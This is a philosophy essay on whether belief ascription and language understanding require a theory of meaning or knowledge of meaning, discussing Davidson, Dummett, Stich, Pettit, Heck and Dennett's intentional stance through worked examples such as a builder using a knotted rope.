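Reporting what others say may not require a theory either. Davidson himself proposed in *On Saying That* (1968) that when we say "Galileo said that the earth moves", we utter "the earth moves" ourselves and present it as saying the same thing as something Galileo said. Quine had compared this kind of report to acting a part, in which we imagine the state of mind behind someone's remarks and then say what would be natural for us in that state. Gauker (2026) goes further and argues that basic communication can rest on thinking in images and be explained without a theory of meaning. He thinks people talk about meaning mainly to regulate how they communicate.

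If this is right, ordinary people do not consult a theory of meaning when they ascribe beliefs, though they still have to understand the words. Someone who knows no Italian can imagine standing at Galileo's telescope and guess some of what he thought, but cannot tell which of his sentences means that the earth moves. Davidson could accept this. Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, quotes him as saying that an interpreter of a particular utterance need not know an entire theory, but only what it implies about that utterance and that it is a theory of the right sort. The second requirement still seems too strong, since most people have never thought about theories of truth.

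### A builder with a knotted rope

A builder, Inés, is marking out a corner of a shed with a rope knotted into twelve equal lengths. She pegs the rope into a triangle with sides of three, four and five lengths, then lays bricks along the two shorter sides without checking the angle. An observer who knows none of her language can reasonably say that she believes the corner is a right angle, because this explains what she does. Stalnaker and Marcus would both credit her with the belief.

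She may also believe the theorem behind the method, that a triangle has a right angle whenever the squares of two of its sides add up to the square of the third, as 9 and 16 add up to 25. The observer could give her a rope with thirty lengths and see whether she pegs it into sides of 5, 12 and 13. If she does, she knows how to make more than one right triangle, but so would someone who had memorised a list of them. He can test her with only a limited number of ropes, and the theorem also covers triangles that nobody will ever build.

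Then Inés explains the theorem to her apprentice. If the observer understands her sentence and takes her to be sincere, he can credit her with the general belief at once. To understand it, he has to know that one of her words means "always" and not "usually", and he will have to learn that from other things she says. Couto quotes Davidson, who thought it absurd to try to learn, without asking, whether someone believes that there is a largest prime. Davidson's reason was that we have no good idea how to establish that someone has such a belief if we cannot communicate with her, not merely that it would be very hard.

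Stalnaker's definition has difficulty with theorems. A theorem is true in every possible situation, so actions that would satisfy Inés's desires if her theorem were true would also satisfy them if any other theorem were true. By the definition, if she believes one theorem, she believes them all. Stalnaker answered that someone who learns a theorem learns that a certain sentence expresses a truth. This lets Inés believe one theorem without believing them all, but only by giving her beliefs about sentences. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds a related tension in Lewis, who denied that thought gets its content from language. Lewis also held that the correct interpretation of a person's total theory is roughly the one that comes closest to making it true, and a theory is naturally thought of as a set of sentences.

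Inés is working late because she believes that the building inspector is coming on 4 June. An observer can see that she is in a hurry and, if he stays until the day, that she is waiting at the gate. He can then tell that she expected somebody that day, but not whether she thought of it as the fourth or as three days away. This matters if she has lost count. If it is 2 June and she thinks it is the first, the fourth is only two days away, and three days from now is the fifth. When she learns today's date, what she does next will show which she had in mind. But she will learn it from another person or a calendar, and an observer who uses this as evidence has to know what the words or numbers mean.

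The evidence thesis therefore looks right about beliefs like these, at least for observers who have only behaviour to go on. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter could also look inside Inés's head, but would still have to identify a brain state as the belief about 4 June by its causes and by what it leads Inés to do. Most of those causes and effects would be reading, speaking, writing and counting days.

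## Whether understanding a word requires knowing facts about its use

An observer who wants to know whether Inés believes her theorem has to find out that one of her words means "always". Inés has used that word since childhood, so it is natural to say that she already knows what he is trying to discover, and that he is slowly building a theory she carries in her head. But there are three different claims one could make about the two of them:

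- The observer uses a theory of meaning to interpret Inés.
- Inés knows such a theory, or at least some of the facts in it.
- Inés speaks in a way that fits the theory, whether or not she knows it.

If the observer succeeds, Inés's speech fits his theory, but it doesn't follow that she knows the theory. Stich (1971), in *What Every Speaker Knows*, pointed out that a theory may describe exactly how a child's body will grow even if the child knows nothing about the theory. According to the knowledge thesis, speech differs from growth in this respect, because understanding a word consists in knowing facts about its meaning or use.

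### Dummett's case for knowledge

The English philosopher Michael Dummett (1925–2011) is the best-known defender of the view that understanding a language involves knowing something. Heck, in *Reason and Language*, recounts that Dummett at first described understanding a language as a purely practical ability, and later criticised that idea at length. In the essay criticising it, Dummett borrowed a joke from P. G. Wodehouse, in which a character asked whether she can speak Spanish replies that she doesn't know, because she has never tried. The reply would be much less absurd if the question were about swimming, because someone who has never been in the water still knows what swimming is, and might find on falling in that she can do it. Someone with no Spanish doesn't know what she would be trying to do. Dummett concluded that learning Spanish involves coming to know something.

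Dummett thought that much of this knowledge is implicit and that speakers show it by using the language. He concluded this because the knowledge can't consist in being able to state what every word means. A speaker would have to state the meanings in other words, and would already have to understand those.

He also stressed that people speak for reasons. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, quotes his description of language use as "the rational activity par excellence". If a woman says that the bank is closed, we can ask for her reasons for saying so and for choosing those words, but we can't ask for her reasons for sneezing. If speech were only a trained response to circumstances, it would be hard to see how she could have reasons for choosing one sentence over another.

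Waights Hickman notes that most defenders of the knowledge thesis have also relied on the fact that speakers understand new sentences. If Inés knows what the words in a new sentence mean and what difference their arrangement makes, we can explain how she understands it. This is a good argument that something in Inés corresponds to the separate words and to the ways of combining them. It is a weaker argument that she has knowledge, because a pocket calculator can add numbers that nobody has added before, and few people would say that it knows any arithmetic.

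Green (2009), in *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning*, defends a careful version of the thesis, on which a person understands an expression that means M only if she knows that it means M. He does not claim that this knowledge is sufficient. A reliable friend might tell you that a certain Hopi sentence means that some alligators are bigger than most footballs. You would then know what the sentence means but hardly understand it, because you couldn't tell which part was about alligators. The same can happen in English. "No brain trauma is too minor to ignore" seems to mean that we should take every brain trauma seriously, but it actually means that we should ignore them all, however minor. Someone who has learned this from a friend but still can't read the sentence that way knows what it means without understanding it. So if understanding a sentence consists in knowledge, that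 knowledge must come from the words and their arrangement.

### Stich's attack

Stich asked what every speaker of a language must know simply as a speaker, and answered, "Nothing, or at least nothing interesting." He agreed that speakers know how to speak, but denied that they need any propositional knowledge. His main target was Noam Chomsky's view that a grammar describes what speakers know, so most of his examples of what speakers might know concern grammar. They include the features all human languages share, the rules of the speaker's own language, and facts about particular sentences, such as that "Flying planes can be dangerous" is ambiguous.

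Most speakers have never thought about universal features or grammatical rules, wouldn't recognise a correct statement of them, and in some cases couldn't understand one. Stich thought we should attribute unconscious knowledge to a person only if doing so explains something. If a grammar already predicts which sentences a speaker will accept, we explain nothing more by adding that she unconsciously knows the grammar. Thomas Nagel had suggested that speakers recognise a rule "from the inside" when a linguist states it well, much as a patient in psychoanalysis may recognise a feeling she had repressed. Stich replied that nobody has this experience with the rules of a modern grammar. Even linguists have to work out what the rules imply and compare the results with their own judgements.

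Facts about particular sentences are a harder case for Stich, because speakers usually give the right answers about them. He compared such a speaker to a Bedouin who always turns 30 degrees at a certain dry riverbed on his way from an oasis to a village. If the Bedouin has never heard of degrees, he doesn't know that the turn is 30 degrees, but he does know that he has to turn *this* way. Similarly, a speaker without the concept of grammaticality can know that one string of words belongs with some others. Stich accepted this, but argued that she comes to know it only when she hears the string, as we learn what a wine tastes like by tasting it. In his view, she acquired in childhood a capacity to make such judgements rather than a stock of beliefs.

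He admitted that he was far more convinced of this than his arguments warranted. His main argument was that we can always ask what justifies a long-standing belief, but a speaker who says that one sentence sounds more like a second than a third can offer no evidence, just as someone who says that two patches of colour look alike can offer none.

The argument is fairly persuasive about grammar but much weaker about word meanings, which Stich did not discuss in detail. If Inés's apprentice learned last week that "quoin" means a stone at the corner of a wall, he can say who told him, and he has believed it ever since. People may also hold long-standing beliefs without remembering any evidence for them, as most people probably do with the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru.

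Michael Devitt later made a claim as strong as Stich's, that a competent speaker could be "totally ignorant" of her language. Smith (2006), in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language*, agrees with Devitt that speakers don't have propositional knowledge of grammatical rules. But Smith argues that we can't explain how people recognise speech as language unless we accept that they know which sounds are words and what those words mean to them. Someone who doesn't know Chinese can hear a Chinese conversation clearly without recognising any words in it.

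### Pettit's cases

Since the 1960s, most philosophers have accepted that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In the standard examples, called Gettier cases after Edmund Gettier, the belief is true only by luck. If a clock has stopped at ten past four, someone who happens to glance at it at that time has good reason to believe that it is ten past four, but doesn't know it. In 2002 Dean Pettit used such cases to argue that understanding is different from knowledge.

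In the first case, you are travelling in Germany, speak moderately good German, and come across the word "Krankenschwester". You ask an old man, who answers with authority, "It means nurse." He is right, but he is senile, knows no English, and says "It means nurse" to every tourist he meets. Your belief is true only by luck, so you don't know that the word means nurse. Yet if a German now tells you "Die Krankenschwester ist nett", you will correctly take her to be saying that the nurse is nice. Pettit concludes that you understand the word.

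Some philosophers have replied that you do know what "Krankenschwester" means. Green reports an argument by Brian Weatherson and Adam Sennett, who imagine you in a ballroom with six native speakers of German and six people who speak only English. They think it is natural to say that seven people in the room know what the word means, you and the six German speakers. Green doesn't share the intuition. You are certainly better off than the people with no German, but it doesn't follow that you are as well off as the native speakers.

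Green himself denies that you understand the word yet. He imagines winning a gadget in a raffle without any idea what it is for, and guessing correctly that it belongs on his bicycle's power meter. Before he has tried it, he is disposed to use the gadget correctly, but he neither knows nor understands what it does. Now suppose that he had found a slip of paper telling him to attach it to the meter. Green understands what to do with the gadget if the manufacturer wrote the slip, but not if it came from the senile man, who puts the same slip on every gadget he finds, even though Green is disposed to do exactly the same things in both cases. He concludes that being disposed to use a word or a tool correctly is not the same as being competent with it. He will understand the gadget after a few rides, just as you will understand "Krankenschwester" after a few conversations in which nobody looks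 puzzled, but by then you will also know what the word means.

This is a good reply, but the comparison isn't quite fair. "Understanding what a gadget is for" more or less means "knowing what it is for", so it is no surprise that the two go together. Suppose that as soon as you leave the bench, someone shouts for a Krankenschwester and you fetch a nurse. It would be odd to say you hadn't understood the shout. But it would be just as odd to say this if you had picked the meaning "nurse" at random, and in that case many people would hesitate to say you understood the word. The intuition seems to depend on whether we are asking if you understood the message or if you have mastered the word, so the case doesn't settle much.

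Pettit also imagined that lightning strikes you in a square in Munich and rearranges your brain, so that German suddenly becomes as intelligible to you as English. Green answers that you would quickly have evidence that you were interpreting people correctly, because the bystanders would seem to be saying things that fit the situation, such as that you looked singed and that nobody should touch you.

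Pettit's second main case is meant to remove your justification as well. Brogaard (2024) retells it in *The rational roles of experiences of utterance meanings*. Mad neuroscientists operate on your brain so that you give the wrong meaning to slightly more than half of the mass nouns you know. You take "mud" to mean pudding and "pudding" to mean mud, but you still take "pasta" to mean pasta. You know about the operation, but not which words it has affected. When Fran says "Let's have pasta for dinner", you believe, correctly, that she is suggesting pasta. Given what you know about your brain, you are not justified in being confident of this. Pettit thinks you still understand her.

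The intuition is stronger here than in the Germany case, probably because you learned "pasta" normally and the surgeons left that part of your vocabulary alone. If they had instead scrambled all your mass nouns at random, and "pasta" had ended up meaning pasta by chance, you would have the same true belief and the same lack of justification, but it would be much less clear that you understood the word. So the case may show that we can keep an ability we acquired properly even after we lose our justification for trusting it, but it doesn't show that any true belief about a word's meaning is enough for understanding.

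In the third case, the surgeons leave your brain alone but convince you that they have altered it. They show you surgical instruments and fake scars, and hire actors to say things like "I had mud for lunch". You come to believe that mass nouns never mean what they seem to you to mean. Lucy then asks for a glass of juice. It seems to you that she is asking for juice, but you conclude that she must want something else, so you don't bring her any. Pettit thinks that you are still a competent speaker, and that the hoax has affected only how you use your competence.

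This is the most convincing of the three cases if it is about understanding the word "juice". Once you learned of the hoax, you would use the word as well as ever without relearning it. But it is doubtful that you understand Lucy, since you have a false belief about what she is asking for. A defender of the knowledge thesis could also say that you never lost the belief that "juice" means juice, and now also hold a conflicting one. People do sometimes insist that they have forgotten a telephone number and then dial it. But you sincerely deny this supposed belief and don't act on it when Lucy asks for juice, so we would need some other reason to call it a belief.

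### Tacit knowledge

Many linguists and philosophers would call this underlying state tacit knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, it is widely accepted that speakers have an internal representation of the rules of their language, which they use in speaking and understanding. Chomsky, who did the most to establish this view, was willing to say that speakers "cognize" their grammar if people objected to calling it knowledge.

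The philosopher Gareth Evans showed how a claim about tacit knowledge could be tested. He described a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Another has twenty-one, one for each name and predicate and one for combining them. The two theories give every sentence the same truth condition, so a speaker who conforms to one conforms to the other. But if a brain injury stops a speaker from understanding all ten sentences containing a certain name, and she understands the rest as before, this suggests that a single state was responsible for her understanding of those ten. She would then have had tacit knowledge of the shorter theory.

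Evans did not think that tacit knowledge of an axiom was a belief. He contrasted a rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food with a man who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat shows what it has learned only by not eating the food. The man may also warn his friends, feed it to an enemy or eat it himself if he wants to die, depending on his other beliefs and desires. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of an axiom was more like the rat's state, because it only helps a person to speak and to understand speech. Stich made a similar point about reasoning. A speaker who tacitly knows a grammatical rule, and who believes that Chomsky is wrong if that rule holds, will not conclude that Chomsky is wrong.

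If Evans is right, tacit knowledge can explain how Inés understands new sentences but does not support the knowledge thesis, because it isn't ordinary propositional knowledge. People who accept tacit knowledge disagree about what is in speakers' heads with those who, like Devitt, think speakers need not represent the rules at all. Whether to call the state "knowledge" matters less, except that people who do may assume it can justify beliefs, as ordinary knowledge can.

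### Understanding as an ability

People also say that a child knows how to talk, or that someone knows how to speak French. Waights Hickman's *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence* lists several reasons for taking such remarks at face value. We usually pick up language, like other practical skills, by joining in. We judge whether people have learned it by what they can do, and they often can't explain how they do it. Understanding also seems to be compatible with luck in much the same way as a skill is.

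Yuri Cath has given examples of people who seem to have a skill although the beliefs behind it are true only by luck. In Brogaard's version of one of them, Penny moves into a flat with a leaking tap, finds a plumbing manual in a drawer, and mends her tap and then her neighbours' taps. The manual was typed by the previous owner's squirrel monkey, which had spent forty years stepping on the keys of a typewriter and once happened to produce several pages of sound advice. Because Penny's beliefs about taps are true by luck, they aren't knowledge, yet she seems to know how to mend a tap. Someone who agrees with Green can reply that she knew how only after the first repair had worked.

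This reply leads back to the dispute about whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Waights Hickman thinks it is. On her view, a person who knows how to do something has practical knowledge of the rules or methods involved, even if she can't put them into words. If she is right, calling understanding "know-how" doesn't help anyone who wants to deny that speakers know facts about their language.

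Brogaard thinks hearers' understanding of sentences is better described as an ability than as know-how. In Brogaard's example, a ballet dancer called Scarlett is performing a dance she has made up, and happens to make exactly the movements of a famous solo from *Don Quixote*. Scarlett is able to make the movements, but she doesn't know how to perform that solo, because she couldn't do it on purpose. Hearers don't usually work out what a sentence means on purpose either. If someone says in English that the house is on fire, an English speaker can't help understanding it.

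Chomsky objected that understanding can't be just an ability. A woman who speaks only English may lose the ability to speak after an injury. When she recovers, she can speak English again without any lessons, but she still can't speak Japanese, so something specific to English must have remained in her. Heck points out that a defender of the ability view can accept this, since the same is true of swimming. Something in an injured swimmer explains why she will be able to swim again when her arm heals, but it doesn't have to be a set of beliefs about swimming.

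An ability can also be flexible enough to handle the malapropisms discussed earlier. Simpson (2010) combines Ryle's notion of know-how with Davidson's passing theories, and argues that communication depends on skill in interpreting other people, not on propositional knowledge of a language. This seems a reasonable description of how a hearer understands Mrs Malaprop, though the skill would be of little use to someone who had never learned the word "epithet".

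### Hearing what is said

Pettit explains why we can't help understanding speech by treating understanding as a kind of perception. In *Understanding language* (2003), he argues that native speakers typically perceive speech as already having content, rather than hearing sounds first and then applying what they know about words. He cites evidence from people with brain damage, and Brogaard describes two especially relevant disorders. People with pure word deafness have trouble recognising the sounds of words. People with word-meaning deafness recognise the sounds but not what they mean, much as people with some visual disorders can see an object but not recognise what it is. If recognising a fork doesn't require a belief that it is a fork, as Brogaard argues, recognising what someone has said may not require a belief about it either.

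Pettit (2010) explains in *On the Epistemology and Psychology of Speech Comprehension* that this question matters because knowledge can justify other beliefs only if it is itself justified. For example, if you conclude that the shop is shut because you believe it is Sunday, we can ask how you know what day it is. Perception can justify a belief without needing justification itself. If you can see a desk, it makes no sense to ask what entitles you to see it. Pettit thinks competence in a language is like perception. It lets us know what people say, but we don't need evidence that our competence is correct, partly because it seems to belong to a specialised system in the brain rather than to the whole person.

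Many supporters of the knowledge thesis agree that we hear meaning in speech. Green accepts this for whole sentences, but thinks that understanding a single word is more like knowing what scissors are for. Heck accepts it too, but denies that it rules out beliefs about meaning. What we know can affect how things look, as when a cushion we mistook for a cat stops looking like one once we realise what it is. Our beliefs about words might affect what we hear in the same way. The experience of hearing meaning is therefore compatible with both views, and Pettit needs the evidence from brain damage to support his own. That evidence shows that recognising meanings can break down separately from recognising sounds, but not that the part which breaks down contains no knowledge.

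It is also hard to say what distinguishes understanding from other ways of finding out what someone said. In *A Plea for Understanding*, Longworth (2009) argues that understanding can't simply be knowledge of what was said, and that it draws on the senses and the intellect together. If Florence makes a remark in Finnish and an interpreter translates it for you, you may know what she said even though you understood only the interpreter.

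### Choosing words for reasons

So far we have considered speakers mainly as hearers, who have little choice about what they understand. But speakers choose their words, and the best argument for the knowledge thesis starts from that choice. Heck asks us to imagine people who communicate much as we do but never notice any words. One of them decides to tell his wife that he loves her, his mouth produces some sounds, and she becomes aware that he has told her so. To both of them it seems like telepathy. These people might sometimes be unsure which of two things a friend had told them, but they could not trace the problem to an ambiguous sentence, as we can when someone says "Fighting administrators can be distracting". They also could not search for a better word or ask what "syzygy" means.

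Heck concludes that we say things *by* uttering sentences, meaning that we have reasons for uttering one sentence and not another. Smith says "The meeting begins at 4pm" because he wants to tell people when the meeting begins and believes that this sentence means that it begins at 4pm. He need not have thought this through. In the same way, a woman may walk to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside, even if she is thinking about something else entirely.

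Waights Hickman uses examples like these to answer Evans directly. David is at a table with Natalia, Jane and Anne, and he wants to arrange a shopping trip with Natalia to buy Jane a surprise present. Only he and Natalia speak Spanish. Switching to Spanish altogether would be rude, so he says, "Let us meet at the market tomorrow and look for a regalo." To do this, he has to combine his knowledge that "regalo" means gift with what he knows about his friends' Spanish and his wish to keep the secret politely. If he had wanted Jane to understand, the same knowledge would have led him to avoid the word. His knowledge of what "regalo" means is therefore like the man's belief about the poison, not the rat's aversion to it.

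Waights Hickman thinks this is also true of knowledge that speakers can't express. Someone who says "Young boys and girls like cats" may pause after "boys" to make clear that the girls can be any age. The speaker is responding to how word order and grouping affect meaning, but would struggle to explain it. Waights Hickman borrows a comparison from Crispin Wright, who imagined small children learning to play chess well before they could talk. If they coped with new positions and put back any piece somebody had moved illegally, we would naturally say they knew the rules.

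The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, who thinks of understanding as a practical ability, would reply that David's case is unusual. She holds that in ordinary conversation we simply voice our thoughts, and any knowledge we have about words plays no part. Waights Hickman answers that a chess player absorbed in her strategy doesn't think about how rooks move, but the rule is still among her reasons, since she would mention it at once if someone asked why she hadn't moved her rook diagonally. The same seems true of adult speakers, who can nearly always say something about why they used one word and not another. It is less convincing for a child of eighteen months who says "juice" and gets some. She may believe that the word means juice, or she may only have learned what to say when she wants it. Heck's claim, however, is explicitly about mature speakers.

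Even for adults, it isn't clear that the argument establishes knowledge. Waights Hickman relies on the principle that a fact can guide what we do only if we know it, and takes an example from Hornsby. Edmund's mother, trying to trick him, tells him that the ice on the pond is too thin to skate on. She thinks it is safe, but it really is too thin. Edmund stays off because he believes her, but the fact that the ice is thin doesn't guide him, since he doesn't know it. By the same reasoning, the fact that "Krankenschwester" means nurse doesn't guide the traveller in Germany. But Waights Hickman also suggests, in reply to Pettit, that knowledge of meaning may be a special kind that is compatible with luck. If so, we need to explain why luck prevents a fact from guiding Edmund but not the traveller.

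Heck avoids this problem by explaining why people say what they do through their beliefs about what their sentences mean, whether or not those beliefs are true or well founded. The traveller will use "Krankenschwester" for the same reasons whether he learned it from a teacher or from the senile man. Pettit's cases of luck and missing justification therefore don't threaten Heck's view. The surgeons' hoax might, but Heck allows that the basic state could be something simpler than a belief, as long as it carries information about what sentences mean. This concession is sensible, but it gives up much of the knowledge thesis, since a state that isn't a belief would not normally count as propositional knowledge.

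### Knowing what a word means and knowing how people use it

The argument from choice also leaves open which facts speakers have to know. Any fluent speaker of English will feel that something is wrong with "He is a bachelor but unmarried", but very few can say what "but" adds to "and". English speakers say "the Thames" but "Lake Windermere", and "go to the cinema" but "go to school", yet most could not tell a foreign student the rule. A student who has memorised several pages of rules about "the" may still misuse it. So being able to state the facts about a word's use is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it well. Waights Hickman thinks this is true of ordinary words too, since people can use a word competently without knowing how to begin explaining it.

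Facts about use can also differ from facts about meaning. Heck gives the example of "Most of the students passed the exam". People rarely say this when they know that all the students passed, so someone who knew only when people say it might conclude that "most" means "most but not all". On the usual view, the sentence would still be true if everybody had passed, but speakers avoid it in that case because "all" would be more informative. We can explain this pattern only if we know what the sentence means and what speakers are trying to do with it. So a record of when people use a word would be evidence of its meaning, but knowing the record would not be the same as understanding the word.

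It is harder to say what knowing the meaning amounts to. Every English speaker can tell you that "snow is white" means that snow is white, but you can also tell that "'The borogroves are all mimsy' means that the borogroves are all mimsy" is true without understanding the sentence it is about. Scott Soames has argued from examples of this kind that speakers know such facts because they understand the words, and not the other way round. Heck replies that there may be more than one way of knowing the same fact. Suppose someone points to a curved timber in the frame of a ship and tells Sue, "That is a futtock." She may acquire the idea of a futtock and the word for it together. Afterwards she can still wonder whether "futtock" means what she thinks it does, or whether the speaker was using it for any large piece of a ship. If she can wonder about this, then the fact that the word means what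 she thinks is real information, and understanding the word could consist in having that information.

This is a good answer for words that people learn by explanation. But nobody explains "but" or "the" to a child this way, and it is hard to find a fact that a child must know to understand these words, apart from facts about what sentences containing them mean. The knowledge thesis is therefore most plausible for mature speakers and words like "regalo", and is probably false as a claim about everyone who understands any word.

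### Interpreting a speaker who has no beliefs about words

If the knowledge thesis fails, Inés could be fully interpretable without having any beliefs about words. The observer would still need axioms for "always" and "triangle" to find out what she thinks about right angles and the building inspector. But those axioms would describe how she speaks, and he would not have to count them among her beliefs. The evidence thesis concerns only what an observer has to do, so it does not depend on the knowledge thesis.

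Pettit reads Davidson as assuming that speakers are in the radical interpreter's position, and so need evidence that they have understood each other correctly. If competence needs no evidence, Inés never had to choose between theories of her neighbours' language. It is then a problem for the observer that several theories would fit the evidence, but this gives Inés no reason to doubt that she understands her neighbours.

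Some mistakes in using a word may not involve a false belief about it. Someone who calls a ketch a yawl may have such a belief, and if she later says "I thought that was what 'yawl' meant", she probably had one. But when a two-year-old calls a sheep a dog, it may be enough to say that she uses "dog" for more animals than we do. We don't need to attribute a belief about the word to her to explain her behaviour. If she can understand "dog" without such a belief, we can't argue that children must have beliefs by the time they understand their first word. This wouldn't affect the evidence from infants who expect two toys and see only one.

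The accounts differ on what a machine would need in order to understand a word. If understanding is propositional knowledge, the machine would need information about what words mean that it could combine with its other information and its goals, as David does with "regalo". It would have tacit knowledge in Evans's sense if a single internal state were responsible for how it handled a given word in every sentence, even if that state did nothing else. On the ability view, the machine would have to use and interpret an open-ended range of sentences correctly, and Green would add that it must not do so by luck. On Pettit's perceptual account, hearing or reading a sentence would have to put the machine into a state whose function was to represent what the speaker had said, so we would have to ask what gave the state that function. For Heck and Waights Hickman, a machine that used language as adults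 do would have to choose its words for reasons, and so would have to be trying to say something.

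## Dennett's intentional stance

People who play chess against a computer talk about its reasons all the time. They say that it moved its bishop because it wanted to protect its queen, or that it thought they had missed a threat. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) argued that we should take such talk literally if it reliably predicts what the computer does. He introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it in *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. He called them stances:

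- From the physical stance, we find out what a thing consists of and what is acting on it, and then apply the laws of physics. A cook does this in a rough way when she predicts what will happen if she leaves a pot on the burner too long.
- From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, we have to go back to physics.
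- From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict that it will pursue its desires in the light of its beliefs.

### Predicting a chess program

The intentional stance has a fixed procedure. Suppose a chess program could take your knight with its bishop, but moving the bishop would let you win a rook two moves later. You would reason as follows:

1. Treat the program as a rational agent.
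2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and its purpose. It ought to know the rules and where the pieces are, and to see that taking the knight would cost it a rook.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have. It ought to want to checkmate you, and so to keep its stronger pieces, and a rook is worth more than a knight.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. So it will leave the knight alone.

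For step 2, Dennett's rule is to assume that a system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. If a man watched somebody load a gun, we don't believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded. But we don't expect a lecturer to know what proportion of her audience wears glasses, because she has no interest in it. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will mostly involve other beliefs that are true. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because he knows that Jones said it, that Jones is clever, and that Jones had no wish to deceive him.

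Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and then lowers his expectations as necessary. If a chess program takes a knight offered as a trap, you may conclude that it looks only one move ahead, and expect it to fall into similar traps later. This procedure often won't identify a single move, but it usually narrows the choice to about half a dozen reasonable ones. You could predict the program's moves more exactly from its code, or in principle from the currents in its chips, but your time would run out first.

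Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively with the intentional strategy is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". The strategy works on mammals, fish and even clams. For example, we can predict that a clam will keep its shell closed until it is convinced that danger has passed. Dennett excluded objects such as a lectern, because the strategy gives us no predictions about them that we couldn't already make. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but we already knew that it wouldn't move.

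### Real patterns

This way of excluding the lectern seems to make belief depend on what we already know. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so it might seem that from their point of view we have no beliefs. Dennett admitted that he had sometimes invited this reading. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which he makes beliefs sound like useful fictions. It summarizes what he saw as an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking" there are no beliefs, but talk of them is "practically indispensable".

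Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords when he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements and affected the market in the same way. If the Martians don't see what these movements have in common, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

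In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is more efficient than a full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, a picture might consist of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white, starting with black, a much shorter description will do. If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, we can list the exceptions in about 90 bits, since ten bits are enough to identify each dot, and the whole description is still far shorter than 900 bits. If we instead set every dot at random, we can't expect any description to be shorter than the full list.

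He then applied the test to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on at the next tick, and otherwise it will be off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Some patterns of cells travel across it, going through a short cycle of shapes as they move, and with enough of them one can build a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. One estimate put the size of a pattern containing such a computer at about ten trillion cells. Someone who knew what the pattern was doing could predict its next chess move by asking what a good player would do, instead of working out the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

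This answers the charge of fiction well, because the shortcut would work for anyone who used it, but it doesn't show that beliefs are nothing more than such patterns. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs were real only if the pattern in behaviour came from a matching pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thought the brain might well turn out to have some version of these structures. But he also thought orderly behaviour could result from many small processes with no matching order among them, much as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing any statement of them. He held that we would still have beliefs if that were so.

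Some later philosophers have tried to make Dennett's position more definite. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far the original account is committed to the reality of beliefs, and proposes a stricter test, on which a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could translate its states into that pattern. This would exclude interpretations that need an ad hoc explanation for every case. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, suggests that interpretationism is right about the beliefs people attribute to each other in everyday life, and that the inner states some cognitive scientists call beliefs are different.

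### Differences from Davidson

Dennett and Davidson both looked for beliefs in a pattern that an interpreter can find in behaviour, but Dennett did not require a believer to have a language. Malcolm's dog counts as a believer because we can predict that it will stay by the oak until it has some sign that the cat is elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists Dennett's theory among four prominent arguments that animals think, and Davidson among the main opponents of that view.

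Dennett's interpreter also doesn't need a theory of meaning. To predict a chess program, you need to know which of its outputs stand for which moves, but that is far less than a theory of a language. But one of Dennett's best examples of the intentional stance depends on language. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says, among other things, "You're coming home early?" and "Pick up a bottle of wine on the way". A human observer who hears this can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it, because she understands English. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating what will happen at every junction on the route. Dennett also asked how anyone could begin to ascribe a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to a person who hadn't asked for them. So he removed the theory of meaning from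 the definition of belief, but his interpreter still has to understand what people say to find out many details of what they believe and want.

Dennett also accepted more indeterminacy than Davidson. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett thought rival interpretations could lead to different predictions about what a person will do next. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret Ella differently, and each bets on her behaviour. Both do much better than chance and attribute their failures to noise. One day Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't, and Brown is right. Dennett denied that this necessarily makes Brown's interpretation better, because Jones may have been right on other occasions when they disagreed. In his view, if neither can find any pattern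 in the failures, Ella's behaviour contains two real patterns, and there is no further fact about which of them gives her real beliefs.

This is much harder to accept than the comparison with temperature. Ella's family would surely think there was a fact about what she intended the day before. Dennett allowed that a close look at the details might have favoured Brown shortly before she acted, but he thought that anyone who looked so closely would have left the intentional stance for one of the other stances.

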